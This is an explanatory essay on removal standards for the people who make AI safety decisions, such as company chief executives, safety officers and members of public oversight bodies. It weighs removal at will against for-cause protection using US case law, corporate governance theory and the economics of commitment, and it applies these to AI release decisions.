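# Removal Standards for People in Charge of AI Safety Decisions

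## What a removal standard is and whose jobs are at issue

A removal standard is a rule about who may dismiss an office-holder, on what grounds and by what procedure. Judges, central bankers, company directors and ordinary employees all hold their jobs under one. Much of the writing about removal standards concerns public officials in the United States, where presidents, Congress and the courts have argued about removal since 1789. The same question now arises for the people who judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to train, use or release. When they decide cautiously, someone else usually loses money or time.

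AI company chief executives, safety officers and members of public AI oversight bodies make most of these decisions. The chief executive normally has the final say within the company. A safety officer is an employee whose job includes judging whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. A public AI oversight body is a government office or commission that tests, supervises or regulates AI developers.

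The main choice is between removal at will and removal for cause. Under the first, whoever holds the removal power may dismiss an official at any time, for any lawful reason or none. Under the second, they may do so only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Two for-cause rules can protect an official to very different degrees, so a proper comparison has to cover who may remove the official, on what grounds, by what procedure, and with what review and remedy.

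### The four elements

Who has the power to remove someone can matter as much as the grounds for removal. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect and remove the directors, and they mostly want a return on their money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed who holds this power when it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board.

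The classic US wording of the grounds for removal is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which roughly means doing the job badly, not doing it, or doing wrong in it. *Saxbe fix notes from AUC* (2026), a set of notes on US law, gives several removal clauses that share the label "for cause" but differ in the grounds they specify. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, had the classic wording. For the National Labor Relations Board, Congress dropped "inefficiency" and added "but for no other cause", so a president could not remove a member just for being slow or muddled. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", with no list of causes.

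Procedure covers what the remover must do before a dismissal takes effect, typically giving notice of the charge and hearing the answer. A removal can fail on procedure alone. When President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for cause, the Supreme Court held that the administration had failed to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The justices did not need to decide whether the alleged cause was sufficient.

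The last element, review and remedy, is easy to overlook but often determines how much the others matter. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a trade commissioner with five years left in his term, to resign. Roosevelt wrote that his mind and Humphrey's did not "go along together" on the commission's policies, but he did not allege inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt removed him in October. Humphrey died the following February, still insisting that he was a commissioner. His estate sued for about four months' salary, roughly $3,500 at his rate of $10,000 a year. The Court ruled for the estate in May 1935, holding that the president could remove a commissioner only on those grounds. It overruled that holding in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

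So a court can rule for a dismissed official long after someone else has taken over her decisions. Reinstatement is a stronger remedy, but it too depends on timing. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that a district court reinstated Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the labor board, but the Supreme Court suspended the order during the appeal. Cook, however, stayed in office during her lawsuit under a lower court's injunction, which the Supreme Court upheld. In a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that lifting the injunction "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment".

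### Fixed terms, consent and constructive dismissal

A fixed term sets the date on which an appointment ends. People often treat it as protection against dismissal, but it can also be only a limit on how long someone may stay. The government argued this in Humphrey's case, and it had a precedent in *Shurtleff v. United States*. There the Court had let a president remove a customs appraiser without giving any cause, although the statute contained the same three grounds. That statute fixed no term, and the justices would not believe that Congress had meant to give appraisers, alone among civil officers, a job for life. Trade commissioners had seven-year terms, and the Court read the term and the grounds together to mean that a commissioner could not be removed early without cause.

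Under the trade commission's statute, as given in OpenJurist's *15 USC 41*, a commissioner whose term has ended stays on until a successor qualifies. An official who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please whoever decides on it, even if she is well protected from removal during her first.

Removal with consent is dismissal that needs a second body's approval, whatever the grounds. Congress once required the Senate's consent before a president could remove certain postmasters, and the Supreme Court struck that rule down in 1926, in *Myers v. United States*. In the argument of Humphrey's case, William Donovan, counsel for the estate, distinguished removal with consent from removal for cause. He said a Senate with a vote on removal could block it "regardless of the merit of the case", whereas a list of causes left the decision with the president and only set the standard he had to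 meet. A consent rule protects an official only if the second body is willing to block the removal, and it may do that for an incompetent ally but not for a competent official it finds troublesome.

Constructive dismissal means driving someone out without formally removing them, by cutting their powers, staff, pay or budget. Employment lawyers mostly use the term for an employee who resigns because the employer has made the job intolerable. A minister can do much the same to the head of an agency by halving the agency's budget. A removal rule that covers only formal dismissal does not prevent this.

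### The default rules for each office

Chief executives generally serve at the pleasure of the board. Section 142 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large US companies, leaves officers' terms to the bylaws or the board and lists no grounds for removing them. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* explicitly states that officers "serve at the pleasure of the board" unless the company's articles or bylaws provide otherwise. OpenAI's board used this power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Companies can contract out of the default. Fortune (2026) found in the registration statement of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, that only holders of its Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman. Since Musk holds most of those shares, Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concluded that no one else can remove him.

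Executives' contracts often mention "cause" too, which creates confusion because the contractual term affects what a dismissed executive is paid, not whether the board can dismiss her. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Business Corporation Act* (1972), a board may remove an officer it appointed "with or without cause", and the officer keeps whatever rights the contract gave. Suppose a contract promises an executive two years' salary if she is dismissed, unless the dismissal is for cause, defined as fraud or a serious crime. A board that dislikes her strategy can still dismiss her immediately, but it owes her the two years' salary. If the board claims fraud, the two sides will fight about the money while somebody else runs the company. A large enough payment may make a board hesitate, but the board can still dismiss her.

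Because the board holds this power over the chief executive, it matters who can remove the directors. Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, with two exceptions. First, if the board is staggered, meaning that directors sit in groups whose terms end in different years, shareholders may remove a director only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Second, if the company uses cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can also block that director's removal without cause, unless the shareholders remove the entire board at once.

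A company cannot simply add for-cause protection of its own. VAALCO Energy, which had neither a staggered board nor cumulative voting, tried to do so, but Delaware's Court of Chancery invalidated the provisions in 2015. *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, describes the ruling. Directors also cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case in which the same court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board. Shareholders can therefore remove a director who keeps raising safety objections, but her fellow directors cannot.

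When one class of shares elects a director, Delaware law gives that class the vote on removing the director without cause. Anthropic's trust holds its own class of shares, so this rule covers the directors it elects. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company also plans to stagger its board once its founders' special voting stock is gone. Delaware law would then let shareholders remove directors only for cause, unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise.

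Safety officers inside companies usually have much less protection than directors. Most US employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, though some reasons are unlawful, including race, sex and retaliation for certain kinds of whistleblowing. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause after a probationary period. Many other countries, including Britain and Germany, require employers to have a fair reason after a qualifying period. A title such as "chief safety officer" doesn't change these rules. The person who holds it may be a corporate officer who serves at the board's pleasure or an ordinary employee whom a manager can dismiss, and either way she has protection only if it is written into a contract or statute.

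For members of public bodies, the removal standard depends first on the statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, where a US statute has no removal clause, courts have long presumed that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official. Legislators who want a different rule have to put it in the statute, and in the United States the Constitution now limits how far they can depart from this default.

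### Independence and accountability

Independence is the ability to decide against the wishes of whoever could punish the decision. The Supreme Court tied it to removal in Humphrey's case, reasoning that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will. Accountability is the duty to answer for decisions to someone who can impose consequences for bad ones. Removal is the bluntest of those consequences, and the majority in the 2026 ruling treated it as what makes officials answerable to an elected president.

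One rule can raise independence while lowering accountability because both definitions refer to the same power to remove someone, often held by the same people. If a chief executive cannot dismiss a safety officer over an unwelcome decision, the officer can hold back a dangerous system without fearing for her job, and she can also hold back a harmless one for bad reasons. A perfect rule would protect only the first kind of decision, but during a dispute the people involved may have no agreed way to tell which kind it is.

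Too little protection from removal tends to encourage pandering, where decision-makers try to please whoever can remove them instead of acting on their own information. Too much protection tends to cause entrenchment, where poor performers stay in office because removing them is too difficult or burdensome.

The trade-off is not strict, because officials can also answer for their decisions by publishing reasons or facing a lawsuit, and an official protected from removal may still worry about her budget or her next job. It also matters to whom someone is accountable, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But ordinary corporate law lets only shareholders elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to favor those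 financial interests. Giving trustees some of that power leaves directors as removable as before but makes them answer to trustees as well as shareholders.

### A three-month delay

Suppose a safety officer has the authority to hold back releases at an AI company. Tests on a new model turn up behavior she cannot explain, and she delays the release by three months to investigate. Her superior has read the same results, knows the field as well as she does, and thinks the model is safe enough to release now.

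If she serves at will, he can dismiss her that afternoon and appoint someone who will approve the release. He does not have to show, or even believe, that she was wrong. She has no claim to the job unless the law forbids his reason for dismissing her. He may not even have to dismiss her, since a remark about her future might be enough to shorten the delay.

Removal for cause puts him in Roosevelt's position, because a disagreement about the risk is not inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He can look for evidence of conduct that is, such as skipping tests she claimed to have run or sitting on the results for weeks. His best argument is probably inefficiency, on the theory that a competent officer would have finished in three weeks. It is hard to say whether that is a finding about her performance or the same disagreement about the risk. A looser clause, such as the Federal Reserve's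 bare "for cause", gives him more room to argue that it is about her performance.

If he must give notice and hold a hearing before she leaves, the three months may end before he can remove her. But if he can remove her at once and let her sue, her successor can release the model next week. In Humphrey's case, almost twenty months passed between the removal and the ruling. Back pay would compensate the officer, but only an order keeping her in post would keep the release delayed.

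Under a consent rule, he has to persuade a second body, such as a safety committee of the board, but he doesn't have to prove neglect. The committee might approve her dismissal because it shares his view of the risk, or refuse it even though she has been careless. Whether she keeps her job depends on who sits on the committee and who can replace its members.

Who can remove the person delaying the release, and how freely, depends on her office. If she is the chief executive, the board can ordinarily dismiss her at will and argue about severance afterwards. If she sits on a public body with power over releases, the power to remove her probably belongs to a president or a minister, and the statute determines how freely he can use it.

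In all of these versions, the superior may be able to get around the removal rule. He could move her testers to another team, or transfer the release decision to a different post and leave her with only the title. If he has the authority to overrule the delay himself, he does not need to remove her.

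## The case for removal at will

Defenders of removal at will would let the superior in that example dismiss the safety officer the same afternoon, without proving anything against her. Judges and economists developed the main arguments for this view with presidents, postmasters and company managers in mind, so how well each applies to AI depends on the office.

### Answering to voters

Voters do not elect regulators, so if a regulator uses public power badly, they need someone they can punish for it, and that person needs a way to control the regulator. A president who cannot remove an official can tell voters that he is not to blame for the official's decisions. In 1789 James Madison told the first Congress that removal preserved a "chain of dependence", in which every officer depends on the president and the president depends on the community. Chief Justice Roberts built on this argument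 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that ended for-cause protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. He also cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that splitting executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

Expertise does not exempt an official from this argument. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote separately that policymaking by technical experts "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values". According to *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson 2008), the main justification for political control of agencies is that electoral majorities should settle such choices about values. Deciding whether to hold back an AI model for three months involves technical questions, such as how likely the model is to cause harm, but it also requires a judgment about how much delay is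 worth accepting to avoid a given risk. A machine-learning expert has no better claim to make that judgment than anyone else.

The argument is strong for public AI oversight bodies, which may have power over companies and citizens who never agreed to it. It is much weaker inside companies, because voters cannot hold a chief executive accountable through her board, even if the board can easily dismiss her. But Hamilton's point about blame still applies. If a chief executive cannot remove the officer who approves releases, she can blame the officer for a harmful release, and the officer can reply that the chief executive set the budget and the deadline.

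### Managers who serve themselves

A second argument comes from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who make decisions on behalf of others. Someone who manages other people's money bears only a small part of the cost of managing it badly. In *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, Bebchuk (2007) lists what executives may do as a result, including building empires, overpaying themselves, promoting cronies and staying in power too long. The threat of replacement gives executives a reason to avoid such behavior, which they lose once they are entrenched.

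Fama and Jensen (1983) argued in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that when the people making an organization's decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organization survives by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others ratify and monitor them. A board at the top has the power to hire, dismiss and pay the senior managers. Fama and Jensen found this arrangement in large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits. This is evidence that successful organizations let boards dismiss managers, but it doesn't show how much worse they would do if dismissal were harder.

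The chief executive of an AI company fits this account closely, because she makes very large bets with investors' money. A safety officer has less chance to build an empire, but she has private interests too. She will probably be blamed for an accident and get little credit for a timely release, so she may delay too often if nobody can dismiss her. A member of a public body may be lenient with a company that she hopes to work for later.

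For safety officers, however, agency theory supports removal at will by the board but not by the executive whose releases the officer reviews. An officer who approves releases is ratifying other people's proposals, and she can't do that properly if those people can dismiss her for refusing. Fama and Jensen saw the same problem among senior managers, whom a board relies on for information about one another. They expected companies to require the board's consent before anyone could dismiss a top manager, which would protect managers from reprisals by their colleagues.

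### Errors that leave no proof

Poor judgment about risk can do great harm without amounting to misconduct. An officer can run every required test, report the results honestly and still be far too optimistic about what they mean. Her record may not reveal this for a long time. Suppose a good safety officer approves a seriously harmful release once in every 100 decisions, and a poor one five times. After ten decisions, the good officer has about a 90% chance of a clean record, but the poor one still has about a 60% chance. If the person with the power to remove the poor officer had to prove poor judgment first, they would probably still lack proof at that point, and would get it only after a seriously harmful release.

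Defenders reply that people with the power to remove someone often know more than they can prove. In *Myers v. United States*, the 1926 postmaster case, Chief Justice Taft wrote that a president or his trusted subordinates must know more than the Senate about the defects of someone who has served under them. He applied this even to officials who decide individual cases. A president may have no right to instruct such an official, but could still remove her afterwards on the ground that her discretion "has not been on the whole intelligently or wisely exercised". In a company, a board that has worked with a chief executive for years may have good reasons to distrust her that would sound weak at a hearing.

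Corporate law already relies on removal at will. According to Bebchuk, courts decline to review whether directors' decisions were wise, partly because judges believe that shareholders can replace directors who decide badly. If directors could be removed only for cause and courts still declined to judge the merits, shareholders could do little about an honest but terrible decision until the directors' terms ran out.

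This argument seems most persuasive for chief executives. A board that doubts a safety officer's judgment can ask for a second opinion or give someone else the final say. It can't do that for everything a chief executive decides, so dismissal may be the only effective response. Removal is less urgent on a public commission with several members, where colleagues can outvote one poor judge of risk, than in a body with a single head.

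But the shortage of evidence is also a problem for superiors deciding whom to remove. In the example above, about one good officer in ten would have approved a harmful release within ten decisions, so a superior who dismissed everyone with a harmful release on their record would lose some good officers. If he relies on his impressions instead, he may mistake disagreement for incompetence. Removal at will helps only if his impressions are reasonably accurate, as Taft assumed.

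### Speed

Removing an official for cause can take a long time, especially if the official goes to court. Ballotpedia reports that President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve in August 2025 and that she was still in office ten months later. AI companies can release several models in that time. Bomboy describes Justice Barrett's objection that the lower court's order would keep Cook in office even if Trump now met the procedural requirements the Court had set out.

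Taft thought that a president who loses confidence in a senior subordinate must be able to remove him "without delay". Roberts found a similar concern in George Washington's letters from the Revolutionary War, in which Washington blamed the Continental Congress's executive committees for constant delay and for neglect of duty that nobody could punish.

Quick removal probably matters most when a chief executive is about to release a system that the board believes is dangerous. If she ignores its instructions, the board can replace her that day and stop the release. Removing a safety officer who wrongly approves a release is less urgent, since her superior can withhold the release. Removing her quickly would matter more if she were blocking an urgent fix to a model already in use. The head of a public body could also cause a dangerous delay by refusing to order a harmful system offline.

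Suspending an officer could provide much of the speed of removing her at will. In 1789 some opponents of presidential removal proposed that the president suspend incompetent or disloyal officers until the Senate could act. Taft later answered that the Constitution mentioned neither suspension nor removal, and that removal was the more necessary power. His argument was about how to read the Constitution, so it doesn't bind a company writing its own rules. A board could suspend an officer on full pay and hold a hearing within a month. Before the hearing, though, the company could release a model she was holding back, so the rule would have to keep her existing holds in place while she was suspended.

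Dismissals can slow an institution down. By the time of the *Slaughter* ruling, the trade commission had only two of its five members left. The Congressional Research Service notes that a quorum requirement, a minimum number of members who must be present, can stop an agency from acting at all. A president who removed several members of an AI oversight body at once might leave it unable to respond to an emergency.

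### Whose interests the remover serves

The power to remove officials makes them accountable to the public only if whoever holds it wants roughly what the public wants. Bebchuk explicitly does not assume this. He supports shareholders' power to replace directors because he expects it to raise shareholder value, and says he would support a system without that power if it served shareholders better. An AI accident might cost shareholders a lot of money, but much of the harm could fall on people who own no shares.

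The shareholders who vote may not be the people whose money is at stake. Strine (2014) points out in *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?* that most direct stockholders are money managers, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, who invest other people's savings. A board that replaces a cautious chief executive to please these managers is therefore answering to people who are themselves agents for other investors.

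Shareholders also use their power much less than the legal theory suggests. Bebchuk found 118 contests between 1996 and 2005 in which a rival group of candidates sought to replace a US company's directors and run it differently. Only 24 were at companies worth more than $200 million, and the challengers won eight of those. In practice, directors whom shareholders could remove at will had little to fear. Fama and Jensen would add that takeovers also put pressure on boards, and that boards do sometimes remove executives who seem to dominate them.

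If the remover has the wrong interests, defenders of removal at will can propose a different remover without making removal harder, as Anthropic did with its trust. This seems like a good answer when the person being removed is a chief executive, provided the new remover is well informed and willing to act.

It is harder to apply to public bodies, where the remover is usually an elected leader and giving his removal power to someone else would weaken the link to voters. Stephenson argues that voters can still gain from partly insulating an agency from presidential control. Presidents may match the typical voter on average, but each one is usually stricter or laxer than that voter wants, so policy swings when a new one takes office. Some insulation reduces those swings.

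This can work even if the agency is biased. Suppose the typical voter's preferred strictness is 0, half of presidents want +10, half want −10, and the agency always wants +10. The voter's loss is the square of the distance between policy and 0, so large errors count for much more than small ones. If presidents decide alone, the loss is always 100. If policy is instead the midpoint between what the president and the agency want, it is +10 under strict presidents and 0 under lax ones, and the average loss falls to 50. Giving the agency full control would return the loss to 100, which is why Stephenson defends only moderate insulation.

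Roberts replied that protected agencies are not really independent and tend to answer to Congress instead. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey himself, who seems to have owed his place on the trade commission more to party loyalty than to expertise. This is a good reply to anyone who expects protection to produce neutral experts, but Stephenson's argument requires only an agency that changes more slowly than the presidency. A better objection for AI is that slow change has its own drawbacks when the technology moves quickly, and the example above leaves them out.

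### When the officer is careful

A president who can remove a reckless officer at will can also remove a careful one. Trump told Rebecca Slaughter, the trade commissioner in the 2026 case, that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but he did not accuse her of doing the job badly. WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* asked whether a president could now dismiss apolitical scientific or health experts. Such dismissals may also make the officials who keep their jobs more compliant. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor quoted Senator Daniel Webster's 1835 warning that an unchecked removal power would breed "complaisance" in place of independence.

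Defenders can point out that people who can dismiss officials have a reason to keep good ones. A chief executive who dismisses a competent safety officer loses the officer's skill and may face an accident that the officer would have prevented. Presidents before Andrew Jackson, apart from Thomas Jefferson, used the removal power sparingly. The law did not change, but Jackson then dismissed hundreds of officials for personal and partisan reasons, according to a history that Roberts cites. So restraint under removal at will is possible but depends on who holds the power.

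The other reply is that whoever dismisses someone remains responsible for what follows. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the ruling gives the power to "any president", so voters who dislike how one president uses it can elect another who will use it differently. Roberts argued that a president answers for the officials he keeps, including those who remain after he removes others. This accountability works best when the dismissal is public and any harm follows soon enough for people to connect the two. Slaughter's dismissal was front-page news, but a safety officer's departure from an AI company may look like ordinary staff turnover. If a model she would have held back causes harm a year later, few people outside the company will know that she objected.

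## The case for protection, for everyone or for overseers only

Opponents of removal at will agree that people who make decisions about risk must answer for them, but they think the threat of dismissal often makes those decisions worse. Some would protect any official who may need to resist a superior. Others would protect only overseers, the people who check someone else's decisions, and would keep the chief executives they check removable at will.

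### Independence and experience

The argument for independence rests mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's doubt, in *Humphrey's Executor*, that officials will resist someone who can fire them at will. The Court also wrote of the removal power's "coercive influence", which can affect officials even if a president never fires anyone.

James Madison defended presidential removal in 1789, but he treated the Comptroller of the Treasury as a special case because the comptroller's work was partly judicial. The three Supreme Court justices who dissented in *Slaughter* quoted his view that there "may be strong reasons" for not letting such an officer serve at the executive's pleasure. A safety officer does similar work if she compares test results with a threshold the company set in advance. The analogy is weaker if the threshold is vague, because she must then decide for herself how much risk is acceptable.

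Protection also gives officials time to learn the job. The Senate committee behind the Federal Trade Commission wanted commissioners to serve long enough to become experts, with staggered terms so that the whole commission would never change at once. The *Slaughter* dissenters also raised Justice Joseph Story's 1833 concern that an unrestrained removal power would discourage honorable people from public service. This could be a serious problem for a public AI oversight body, whose best candidates can probably earn much more at the companies it oversees.

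In AI, though, officials may gain experience quickly and soon find it out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days. At that rate, a commissioner with a seven-year term would see about 23 major releases, and what she learned from the first few might be of little use by the end. The need for experience therefore supports terms of three or four years better than terms of seven.

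### Promises that people can believe

A government or company may also want to protect an official so that other people will believe its promises. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that policymakers who always choose the best available action can end up with worse results than policymakers who bind themselves in advance. This can happen even if they want what the public wants and understand the effects of their actions.

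One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people believed the government would never pay for dams, they would live elsewhere. But once houses exist, dams are worth their cost, so people build there expecting dams, and the government then builds them. The government is not shortsighted at any point, but when it decides about the dams, it has no reason to consider how expectations of that decision affected where people built.

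The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) works through the case of inflation. Employers and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and unemployment falls:

u = u* − α(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* its normal rate, π inflation, πᵉ expected inflation, and α the strength of the effect. The policymaker wants zero inflation and unemployment of ku*, where k is less than 1, and puts a weight of γ on inflation. She therefore tries to minimize ½(u − ku*)² + ½γπ². But everyone can predict what she will do, so expected inflation equals actual inflation, unemployment stays at u*, and inflation is:

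π = α(1 − k)u*/γ

Suppose that normal unemployment is 5%, the policymaker wants 3%, and α and γ are both 1. Inflation is then 2%, and unemployment is still 5%. If she could have committed to zero inflation, prices would have been stable and unemployment would still have been 5%.

A promise to halt a dangerous release can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI company promises a regulator not to release its next model if the model fails a safety test. If the regulator believes the promise, it will drop planned inspections that would cost the company $100 million. The model has a one-in-five chance of failing. After a failure, halting would cost the company $300 million in lost sales, while releasing would cost it $200 million in expected damage to its business.

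Before the test, the promise is a good deal for the company. Keeping it would cost an extra $100 million in one case out of five, or $20 million on average, and would save $100 million in inspections. But after a failed test, the company has already avoided the inspections, and it can save $100 million by breaking its promise. The regulator can predict this, so it goes ahead with the inspections. The company is $80 million worse off than if it had been able to bind itself to keep the promise.

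The chief executive may have meant the promise when she made it. The figures also leave out harm to people outside the company, and that harm gives the public another reason to want the promise to be binding.

### The conservative central banker

Governments have tried to solve the inflation problem by handing the decision to someone else. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain from a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example above, a banker with a γ of 4 would cut inflation from 2% to 0.5% without raising average unemployment.

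This works only if the government cannot immediately overrule or replace the banker. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, explains that Congress may sincerely want lower interest rates once the public has formed its inflation expectations, but will still reappoint the banker because his presence keeps next year's expectations low.

An AI company could similarly let a safety officer who is more cautious than its chief executive decide whether to halt a release. If the chief executive can dismiss her after a failed test, her authority gives the regulator no more reason to believe the company's promise to halt. Protecting her from dismissal makes the promise depend on her preferences instead of the company's.

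However, a safety officer can be too cautious. Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because one who cared about nothing else would respond badly to a shock such as a war. Similarly, a safety officer who would never approve anything would make a promise to halt completely believable, but she would also block a model that people urgently needed to defend themselves against attacks using other models.

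Rogoff also discusses a more basic objection, that an independent central bank is a "mere veil" because a government will overrule it as soon as the two seriously disagree. He answers that overruling the bank takes time, since the people who benefit from its decision can stall the legislature, and that even a short delay can make a commitment useful.

A company may have no such delay, and its board could dismiss the safety officer or rewrite her powers in one evening. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that Kydland and Prescott suggested a legislated lag between making a policy decision and putting it into effect. A company could similarly make any dismissal of its safety officer take effect after 90 days and keep her holds on releases in force until then. This would give it some of the benefit of commitment without having to define what counts as cause for dismissal.

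Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, shows how a promise to halt can fail. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, quotes Anthropic's pledge to "pause the scaling" or delay the deployment of new models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote of moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

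The change hurt Anthropic's credibility. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any AI company's safety promises. Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict roughly this. But if rivals would not have slowed down, Anthropic might have lost its influence by keeping a binding pledge, without making anyone much safer, so the case also supports Rogoff's point about flexibility.

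GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy also committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Protecting the officer's job would not have saved the pledge unless the company had also needed the officer's consent to change the policy.

At most companies, a protected officer would have only a weak promise to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when their safety measures fell short. The best four, including Anthropic before it dropped its pledge, scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

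### Protecting overseers and not executives

The commitment argument could justify protecting chief executives too. A chief executive whom nobody could remove could keep a promise to halt even if investors wanted her to break it. But if she chose to break it herself, nobody could replace her.

The narrower proposal avoids this by setting a different removal standard for each office. An independent board could dismiss the chief executive at will, but the chief executive could dismiss the safety officer only with that board's consent. A president or minister could remove a member of a public AI oversight body only for cause.

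One reason to treat overseers and chief executives differently is that an overseer can usually only stop a release, while a chief executive can start one. Suppose a chief executive and a safety officer would each wrongly approve one dangerous model in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 25 gets past both. If the officer approves whatever the chief executive wants for fear of dismissal, the figure rises to one in five. However, the extra check also holds back more safe models. If each would wrongly hold back one safe model in ten, together they would hold back 19 in 100.

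A board also can't use its power over the chief executive well unless it knows what is going on. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies need a team that is independent of senior management and tells the board whether the company's risk management works. He bases this on the Three Lines Model, which is especially common in finance. Product teams, the first line, are responsible for managing the risks they create. Risk specialists, the second, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third, report to the board on how well the other two lines are doing.

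A safety officer who reviews releases would normally belong to the second line, so she would work more closely with management than an auditor does. Schuett's reasoning still applies to her, because a board that hears about risk only through the chief executive will have trouble telling when to replace him. She would also need a rule that she can be dismissed only with the board's consent, a protection Fama and Jensen expected for top managers. International standards for bank supervision already call for such consent before a bank dismisses its chief risk officer.

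Other writers have proposed ways to strengthen the board's side of this arrangement. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an in-house chief auditor work with outside specialists, since insiders can see more sensitive information but may be less independent. They hope this will help companies follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board.

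All of this depends on the board staying independent. Fan and Nguyen recount that, within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within a week, and Adam D'Angelo was the only previous director on the new board. A safety officer whose job had depended on the old board's consent would then have relied on people who owed their seats to Altman's return.

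The narrower proposal also lets an impatient board remove a careful chief executive. Its supporters can answer, as defenders of removal at will do, that the solution is to change who elects the directors. The weakness remains serious where investors still control the board.

### Who oversees the overseers?

A for-cause removal rule protects bad overseers as fully as good ones. It protected William Humphrey, who, according to a history Justice Gorsuch cited, had close connections with lumber interests that had suffered bad publicity from a trade commission investigation. Schuett accepts that senior managers can capture internal auditors, and that audits help only if the auditors are good at spotting practices that don't work.

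A protected overseer may also dislike the law she is supposed to enforce. In Humphrey's case, the government argued that enforcing new kinds of regulation might take "wholehearted sympathy" with the law's purposes as well as ordinary efficiency. A new AI law could achieve very little if the official in charge thought it was a mistake and did only the minimum.

Financial conflicts of interest are another problem that removal rules don't address. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI systems own shares in the companies that build them. It recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit, that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they hold, and that an auditor's pay not depend on the result. A company could apply the same principle to its safety officer by paying her in cash instead of shares.

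Appointing another overseer to watch each overseer would never end, so supporters of protection usually propose limits on the overseer's own power.

Fixed terms limit how long a bad overseer can stay. If safety officers serve a single four-year term, the company will be rid of a poor one within four years without having to prove anything, and officers don't have to worry about reappointment. But the company also loses good officers after four years.

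The government argued in 1935 that fixed, staggered terms and seats for both parties could secure a commission's independence without any limit on removal. It cited several commissions that Congress had set up this way, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Gorsuch noted in 2026 that the SEC had generally stayed independent in practice. But Justice Sotomayor objected that a president with unlimited removal power can end a term early or dismiss every member from the other party. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the trade commission's two Democrats and left its two Republicans in place. Fixed terms therefore seem useful alongside protection from removal but unreliable as a substitute for it.

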